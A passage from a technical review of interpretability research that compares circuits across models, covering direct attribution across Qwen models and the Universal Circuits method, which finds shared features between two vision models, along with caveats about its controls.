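Shao and colleagues suggest that Qwen's components are organised differently or that its attribution scores are noisier. Noise is an unlikely explanation for the last pair in the table, because direct attribution works well in both models. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* finds very consistent circuits across Qwen models for comparing numbers, although models from other families do it differently. DFA may therefore be missing a real correspondence. Circuits are less likely to carry over between architectures. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) finds that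 models with about a billion parameters build different circuits for the same combined tasks, and suggests looking for regularities within a class of models instead of transferring specific circuits.

The practical benefit of DFA is also modest for now. Once W is trained, a new task needs only scores from the small model, but the attribution patching it replaces takes only a few passes through the large model.

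### Shared features in two vision models

*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, by Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, introduces Universal Circuits (2026), which trains transcoders that span several layers and two models at once instead of matching components. The training losses reward few active features and outputs close to those of the original models. The researchers then prune these features to get a circuit for each class, such as "rabbit", in each model. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) had aligned the concepts that different vision models represent, and Universal Circuits also covers how features in one layer contribute to later ones.

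For each pair of models, the two class circuits typically shared a few hundred features. These alone gave 89 to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features existed in both models but belonged to only one model's circuit, so the models can represent the same concept but give it different weight in a decision.

This method compares the models by what their features do, since a shared feature can involve entirely different neurons in each model. It trains the features instead of a mask over the models' own components. This makes sharing easier to find, but training both models' features together also makes sharing more likely. Testing a pair with one untrained model would show how much sharing the method finds when there is little to share. The percentages for the shared features are relative to the full circuits rather than the original models, so they also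 depend on how well the transcoders imitate those models.

The researchers also transferred a class from one model to the other without any gradient steps in the receiving model. This is stronger evidence than the overlap, because the transferred features had to work with the rest of a different network.
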